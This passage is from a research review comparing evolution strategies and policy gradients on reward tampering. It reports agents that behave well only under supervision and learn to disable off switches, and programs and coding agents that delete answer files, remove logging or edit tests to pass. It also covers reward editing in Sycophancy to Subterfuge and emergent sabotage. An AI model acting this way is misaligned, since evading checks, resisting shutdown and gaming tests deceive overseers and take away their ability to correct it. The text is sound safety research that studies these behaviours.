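Empirical Sarsa:  reward + γ × value of the next action that takes place
```

Q-learning uses the Bellman optimality equation. Sarsa, a related method, uses the Bellman policy-value equation, which has two versions when the action the agent chooses can differ from the one actually carried out.

| Objective | Method | Allows for an override now | Allows for later overrides |
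|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box reward maximization | Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Bellman policy values, with chosen actions | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Bellman policy values, with actual actions | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

Langlois and Everitt proved that the table-based versions of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values for a world without overrides if the agent takes every action infinitely often in every situation. Virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop exploring. Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions if its equations have a solution, but Langlois and Everitt give an example where no solution exists. Evolution strategies (ES) has no comparable guarantee because it searches locally and can get stuck.

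In the main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the simulated task earns a reward of 0, and exploiting a flaw in it earns 1. Completing the real task earns 2, and exploiting the flaw there earns 3. Before the agent acts on the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

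| Method | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

These averages follow from the rules. Each method ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. A policy that always chose the real task and completed both honestly would average 1.8.

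Q-learning keeps trying the exploit because, when the supervisor aborts the task, it assigns the −3 to aborting and leaves its estimate for exploiting the real task at 3. ES needed far more training, but it compared whole policies by their actual returns and so found one that behaved well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt liken this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it can safely stop. They argue that Q-learning's poor result may be preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

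In a second test, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. A supervisor might stop it permanently on the way, unless it first pressed a button that disabled the off switch. ES and Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone. (Individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies, probably because the fixed learning rate made training unstable.)

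Ignoring overrides is sometimes less safe. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but then 90% of its actions were replaced with random ones, which tended to take it away from the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Q-learning could also learn to avoid it if the engineers recorded the action the agent chose and treated the random replacement as part of the environment. So what counts as an override depends partly on how the engineers set up training.

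### Where REINFORCE and evolution strategies came apart

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only in a small extra experiment. The agent chose between three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever arms the policy was least likely to choose. The best response was therefore to put a lot of probability on the worst arm.

ES put 65% there, 33% on the middle arm and 2% on the best, for an average reward of 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the best two arms and averaged −0.54. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best arm and averaged −0.46.

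This shows an exception to the argument that REINFORCE and ES follow nearly the same gradient when parameter noise is small. The derivation of the policy gradient leaves out the environment's probabilities because they don't depend on the parameters θ. If the environment responds to the policy itself, they do. The gradient of the actual return uses the probability of the action that takes place, P_A, while REINFORCE uses the policy's own probability:

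```
actual return:  E[ R(τ) · Σ_t  ∇ log P_A(a_t | π_θ, s_t) ]
REINFORCE:      E[ R(τ) · Σ_t  ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]
```

ES measures the return of each altered policy, which includes the effects of the environment's response to that policy. This could matter if a supervisor decides what a model may do by inspecting its parameters or testing it separately. But if the training program treats the test as another step of the episode, REINFORCE can credit behaviour in the test for the return that follows. An engineer could therefore remove much of this difference between ES and REINFORCE without changing the update rule.

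The off-switch test gives less reason to expect a difference. With the full return, REINFORCE credits an early button press for everything that follows, including reaching the goal without an interruption, so it would probably also learn to disable the switch if it tried the button often enough. Q-learning's good behaviour in that test is not evidence about policy gradients.

There seem to be no larger tests of either result. Hubinger has written code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the override model to drones that have to avoid other aircraft. It studies how well a drone recovers when it regains control, and its best design reduced collisions after an override by 74%, but it doesn't test which training algorithms lead a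 drone to resist being overridden.

### Planning ahead without wanting reward

Both sets of experiments show that the training algorithm can change which incentives an agent acts on, even when the rewards stay the same, but they can't show that any agent values reward. The prisoner's dilemma agent has one parameter, and cooperating more doesn't give it a concept of the future or of reward. The ES agent that fooled the supervisor is a table with one number for each action in each situation, and it can behave differently in the two tasks without any concept of a supervisor.

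The commenter faul_sname doubted that training would often favour planners. They expected the outer loop in *Non-myopia stories* to produce collectors that simply repeat whatever got stamps in the past, including actions that bring in stamps on later days.

A more capable agent might actually plan for later episodes, but we still wouldn't know what it wanted from them. A robot that wants as many button presses as possible this week has a reason to move the bin next to the sofa, and so does one that wants as much trash as possible put away this week. If button presses always follow trash being put away, PBT favours both robots equally over one that cares only about today.

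## Experiments on reward tampering under evolutionary search and policy gradients

An agent can tamper with its reward without wanting reward, so tampering is much easier to study than motive. *Reward tampering and evolutionary computation* by Nilsen, Nygaard and Ellefsen (2023) is the most direct study of tampering under evolutionary methods. They evolved small neural networks in two grid worlds where an agent earns more by interfering with its reward than by doing the task.

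### Two worlds where tampering pays

Both worlds come from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. The agent moves one square at a time for 100 steps, and then the world returns to its original layout.

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can push a diamond and three rocks around. At every step it earns 1 if the diamond is in the goal area and loses 1 for each rock there. The agent can change this rule by stepping on two special squares. One reverses the sign of the reward for the diamond, and the other reverses it for rocks, so that rocks in the goal area earn reward.

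Nilsen and colleagues also kept a safety score, which they hid from the algorithms and which counts only reward earned in the intended way. We can work out both scores from the rules:

| In the goal area | Rule for rocks | Reward per step | Safety score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | Original | 1 | 1 |
| The diamond and all three rocks | Reversed | 4 | −2 |

The intended solution scores 93 because the diamond is in the goal area for 93 of the 100 steps. An agent that reversed the rule for rocks and got everything into the goal area would score higher, even if it earned nothing for the first 76 steps.

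In Tomato Watering, the agent waters dry plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for each plant that appears to be watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, all the plants appear watered whatever their real state, so it can collect the maximum reward by walking there and staying.

The study compared four evolutionary algorithms. They all mutated and recombined networks in the same way, but they differed in which networks they kept:

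- NEAT favours networks with a high total reward. It also shelters groups of genetically different networks from direct competition with each other.
- Novelty search ignores reward and favours networks that behave differently from the rest of the population.
- Novelty search with local competition favours networks that are unusual and also earn more than others with similar behaviour.
- MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the network with the highest reward in each cell.

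The last three algorithms need a description of behaviour to compare. In Rocks and Diamonds, Nilsen and colleagues used the final positions of the diamond and rocks. In Tomato Watering, they used the number of plants watered and the number of different squares visited. They ran each algorithm ten times in each world, with a million evaluations per run.

| Algorithm | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering |
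|---|---|---|
| NEAT | No network with a high safety score in any run | Best safety scores around 5 |
| Novelty search | Found the intended solution in all ten runs | Little variety, and nothing close to human performance |
| Novelty search with local competition | Found the intended solution in all ten runs | Some networks close to human performance, about 16 |
| MAP-Elites | Found the intended solution in all ten runs | Some networks close to human performance |

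NEAT did badly because tampering earned the most reward. Protecting groups of networks with different wiring didn't help, since differently wired networks can behave identically, and the best networks in every group ended up tampering. MAP-Elites could keep the intended solution because it put worlds with the rocks outside the goal area in a different cell from worlds with the rocks inside, so the two strategies didn't have to compete on reward.

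This success is limited, because the algorithms that searched for diversity also evolved many tamperers. In Tomato Watering, the number of tamperers under the last two algorithms kept growing throughout the runs. An engineer who took the highest-scoring network would get a tamperer. Nilsen and colleagues showed that the engineer could instead go down the ranking, reject each network that tampered, and reach a safe one fairly quickly. But this works only if the engineer can recognise tampering, and the researchers used the hidden safety score to do that.

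The results also depended heavily on how behaviour was described. In a second set of runs, the algorithms compared networks using only their actions, with no knowledge of the task. Local competition and MAP-Elites still often found the intended solution in Rocks and Diamonds, but failed in Tomato Watering, where every network in the final populations from local competition ended up tampering. These networks took different routes to the same square, and the algorithm counted that as diversity.

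Nilsen and colleagues suggest that the two worlds differ in how hard tampering is. In Rocks and Diamonds, tampering takes more skill than the task, so a population can learn the task first. In Tomato Watering, tampering is so easy that it removes the pressure to learn anything else. This explanation fits the argument about which strategies training discovers, and it would apply to a policy gradient too. The study didn't include one, so it doesn't show whether NEAT tampers more than PPO would.

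The experiment also can't show what goals the networks learned. Rocks and Diamonds starts from the same layout every time, so a network could get a top score by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Testing for more than that would have required moving the special squares, or swapping their effects, and checking whether a trained network still went to whichever one increased its reward.

### Programs that defeated their tests

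Researchers in evolutionary computing had shared stories of such tampering for years. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 of them, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The stories show that tampering requires little intelligence, but they can't show how often it happens, because the collection includes only the best submissions.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing.

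Deleting the files was reward tampering, but it also gave perfect scores to competing programs, so the program gained little advantage over them. Nothing in the case suggests that the program understood what the files were for.

In another case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared.

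Ofria then made the test inputs look like the normal ones. The organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. The organisms' earlier response to the test inputs resembles that of the evolution strategies agent that Langlois and Everitt trained, which behaved well only while a supervisor was checking. The organisms needed only a response to particular inputs to do what we would call deception in a person.

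Newer systems use a language model to write the changes. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent built around a language model repeatedly rewrites its own program. One experiment was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools. The scoring code looked for special markers that recorded each use of a tool. One version of the agent removed the code that logged these markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then had no markers to find, so the agent got a high score without solving the problem.

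The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent. This kind of cheating happened more often when they didn't hide it, which suggests the model used what it knew about the check. A randomly mutated program can't do that. The result doesn't show whether the model cared about the score or was following its instructions to improve it.

Similar cases turn up in other code-search systems:

- In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs with the help of language models, describes a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A second model checked for likely loopholes before each search began, but reward hacking was still common.
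- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. Two of the evolved programs kept everything, because the scoring code didn't check whether they had stayed within the limit.

A single program that cheats to inflate its score can take over the population in these systems, as a single robot could among the thousand. To prevent this, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent inspect each program's code and bars programs suspected of cheating from becoming parents.

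But code search is poor evidence about what selection does to a network's motives. Selection acts on the programs, while the language model that writes them usually keeps the same parameters. If the model writes code that redefines the length of a list, that behavior may come from its earlier training, which probably included policy gradients.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Policy-gradient training found more loopholes in simulated regulations than an evolutionary search with the same budget. This comparison has the same problem, however, because the search evolved written strategies rather than the model's parameters. Comparing how the two methods affect a model would require evolving its parameters.

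### Shorter answers from evolution strategies

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* provides the main evidence that ES might lead to less reward hacking than policy gradients. Its researchers used ES and GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to give shorter answers. The reward was:

```
reward = −| length of answer − length of shortest correct answer |
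```

The researchers trained the models on only two questions. The first was what 3 + 5 equals, and the shortest correct answer was "8". The second was whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, and the supplied answer was "No". The researchers then tested the trained models on eight other short questions.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. For the sum, any single character gets the same reward as "8", so a model that learned to print a random symbol would get the maximum reward.

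Some of the GRPO models did roughly this, giving short answers made of meaningless symbols. The researchers could prevent it by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. None of the ES models hacked the reward, even without this penalty.

| Method | Setting | Average reward | KL divergence from the original | Reward hacking |
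|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | Penalty of 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | Penalty of 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | Penalty of 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| ES | Noise of 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| ES | Noise of 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

Higher rewards are better, and the best answers score around 1. Each setting had four runs, but the averages in the first two rows exclude runs with reward hacking.

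The experiment was small, with four ES runs at each of three noise levels. Even if all 12 runs were independent tests of the same method, it would be unsurprising to see no hacking if the true rate were as high as 20%. The evidence that ES never hacks is also slightly weaker than the table suggests, because *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a post recommending the work, mentions "a couple of examples" of hacking under ES.

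### Whether staying close to the original explains it

The distances only partly support the explanation that ES avoided nonsense by staying closer to the original model, which gives sensible answers. ES with the smaller noise stayed much closer than any GRPO setting. But ES with the larger noise ended up at a distance of 0.813, almost the same as the GRPO models that had no penalty and didn't hack. With a penalty of 0.0167, GRPO moved about twice as far and didn't hack either. The distances varied a lot between runs, so these comparisons are rough, but distance alone doesn't separate the models that hacked from those that didn't.

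Later work also casts doubt on whether ES generally stays close to the starting model. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found slightly less KL divergence under ES than under GRPO after training on arithmetic puzzles (0.23 against 0.29). But when the same model was later trained on chemistry, ES changed its chemistry answers far more (1.10 against 0.07). Training on mathematics also changed answers to unrelated reading questions much more under ES (0.23) than under GRPO (0.01). The paper concludes that the advantage of ES "is not universal".

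Staying close to the original model helps only if that model already behaves well in the relevant way. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) makes this point about penalties in GRPO. Among the answers that the reward accepts, a penalty pulls the model back towards the original's mix of honest answers and hacks. In one set-up, ordinary training would have reduced the share of hacks, but a strong penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In the conciseness task, staying close helped because the original model was far more likely to answer "8" than to print a random symbol. It would not help in the same way if the pretrained model already tended to game its tests.

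*Evolution Strategies at Scale* offers two further explanations. One is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it more chances to find a symbol that satisfies the reward. The other is that ES favours solutions that are robust to parameter noise.

The first seems more plausible here. Suppose GRPO samples 30 answers to the sum, and 28 of them are 41 characters long. The other two are "8" and "#". Both get a reward of 0 while the rest get −40, so both get a normalized score of about 3.7, and GRPO strengthens them equally. The original model would usually produce "8" much more often, so "8" should normally win. But if the model happened to sample more symbols early in training, "#" could become more likely than "8". Once every answer has the right length, all the rewards are equal and nothing pushes the model back towards "8".

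ES is less likely to start this process, because each noisy copy gives its most probable answer. A copy would output a symbol only if the symbol became more probable than "8". This advantage depends on the hack being rare in the original model and getting no more reward than the honest answer. It wouldn't help much where a hack gets more reward and the model can approach it gradually, for example by flattering a grader.

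The robustness explanation is less convincing, because a model that prints a symbol in reply to everything might tolerate parameter changes very well, perhaps better than one that still has to work out the answer. One commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* suggested a measurement that would test the explanation directly, which is to compare how quickly the reward falls as noise increases around a hacking solution and around other solutions.

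ES has also exploited a faulty score in older work. The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes an evolution strategy that played the Atari game Q*bert. It found a previously unknown bug and collected a huge number of points by following a particular pattern of moves, without becoming good at the game.

GRPO may also have performed below its best in the conciseness task. On arithmetic puzzles, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports 14.8% accuracy for a smaller Qwen model after GRPO and 37.3% after ES. With the same model and type of puzzle, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for ES. The second paper suggests that the implementation, settings or evaluation method could explain the difference. If such details can almost quadruple GRPO's accuracy, they could also affect how often it hacks the reward.

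The two 2026 comparisons weaken the explanation, but they neither replicate nor refute the original result, because neither tested reward hacking. The difference between ES and GRPO on the conciseness task may be real, but a short correct answer gets full marks, so a model never has to choose between reward and correctness. The result shows which of several equally rewarded answers each method happened to reach, and is not evidence that either method produced a model that wanted reward.

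### What policy-gradient training has shown

The best-known early experiment on tampering in language models is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. The model first learned to flatter users' political views, and later to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

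The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. In 7 of those, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

Training on simple forms of gaming can therefore make a model tamper in a situation it has never encountered, which is more general than a habit of bumping into a button. But in the checklist task, the model had already earned reward by editing a file that determined its score, and the final task included another such file. The model may have learned to change whatever file is keeping it from a good result. It never had to choose between finishing the task without reward and getting reward without finishing the task.

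Coding agents now do similar things in ordinary software tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems where they can write the expected answers straight into their programs or edit the test files. The benchmark checks for hacking with extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both hacked explicitly. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

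Nobody updates the agents' parameters during such a benchmark, so passing the tests brings them no reward in the technical sense. An agent that edits a test could be pursuing a reward it imagines, could simply want the tests to pass, or could be repeating something that worked in training. A judge that reads the edited file can't tell which, because all three produce the same file.

Another possibility is that a model cares about whether the grader accepts its answer, but not about the reward that training then calculates. In the robot's case, this would be like wanting the person to look pleased, whether or not they press the button. In most training, acceptance and reward are perfectly correlated, so reward hacking alone can't show which one a model cares about.

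*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most useful evidence on motive. In its experiments, a model was given information about ways to cheat and then trained on real coding tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by attempting sabotage and reasoning about malicious goals. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

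Two models can therefore earn reward through the same hacks and turn out differently. This supports Turner's view that reward doesn't fix what a system ends up wanting. The sabotage is also hard to explain as a pursuit of reward, since the coding tasks didn't reward it. The model seems to have learned something broader about what sort of system it was, similar to Turner's concern that models may act out a stereotype of AIs. But a model can have several motives at once, and the experiment doesn't rule out that one of them was a desire for reward.

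How widely a hack transfers also seems to matter. *Wrong the Same Way* compared a single policy, with parameters shared across all prompts, with a separate policy for each prompt. As the researchers changed one setting of the task, the shared policy went from hacking about 5% of the time to hacking all the time, and its accuracy fell from 93% to zero. The separate policies always hacked less than the model they started from. *Physics of RL* attributes a similar advantage to a motive that carries over between tasks. But a shared trick would have the same advantage, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy had a general motive.

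To separate these possibilities, researchers need to change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues do this to measure reward-seeking, by instilling contrasting beliefs. For instance, we could convince one copy of the robot that the person presses the button for a tidy floor, and another that the person presses it for an empty bin, while both know that the person really wants a tidy floor. If the second copy keeps emptying the bin, the presses seem to matter to it more than the person's wishes. If both tidy the floor, they are probably not seeking presses.

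### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have run the most direct test of whether Turner's claim depends on policy gradients. The test would be to train the same model to the same return with a policy gradient and, separately, with an evolutionary method, then let each trained model choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task for no reward.

Parts of this experiment already exist. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* tested models that ES and GRPO had trained to similar accuracy, and its tests could have included a choice between reward and task. Nilsen and colleagues used a hidden score that separates tampering from honest work, but did not train with a policy gradient. Krueger and colleagues changed the outer training method while keeping the rewards the same, but their agents had only one parameter.

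If getting the reward and doing the task always require the same behaviour in training, the experiment would test which motive each method happens to favour. If they often require different behaviour, both methods will push the model to follow the reward, and the experiment would test how quickly they do so. Both versions are worth running. The final test should choose answers the same way for every model, because ES usually trains on a model's most probable answer and GRPO on random samples.

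Comparing the two methods would also take many training runs. If one method produced a reward-seeker in half of its runs and the other in a fifth, researchers would need about 39 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each model thousands of questions wouldn't replace these runs, since all of a model's answers come from the same training run. Most experiments so far have used one to ten runs per setting.

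The table lists the main experiments and whether they tested for a preference for reward over the task.

| Method | Behaviour observed | Was motive tested? |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT, which selects on total reward (Nilsen and colleagues) | The best networks tampered in both worlds | No |
| Evolution that also seeks diversity (Nilsen and colleagues) | Tampering, alongside some networks that did the task | No |
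| Evolved programs and digital organisms (Lehman and colleagues) | Deleted the target files; stopped copying during tests | No |
| Evolutionary code search (*Darwin Godel Machine* and similar systems) | Removed logging; redefined the length of a list | No |
| Evolutionary search over written strategies, and policy-gradient training (Liu and colleagues) | Both found loopholes, policy gradients more | No |
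| ES on a language model (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*) | Short answers, with no reported hacking | No |
| GRPO on the same model and task (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*) | Meaningless symbols in some runs with little or no penalty | No |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can game (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*) | Edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials | No |
| Reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allow cheating (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Cheating, and wider misbehaviour unless prompts allowed cheating | Partly, through behaviour in other settings |
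| Commercial coding agents (Gabor and colleagues) | Explicit hacking by Codex and Claude Code | No |
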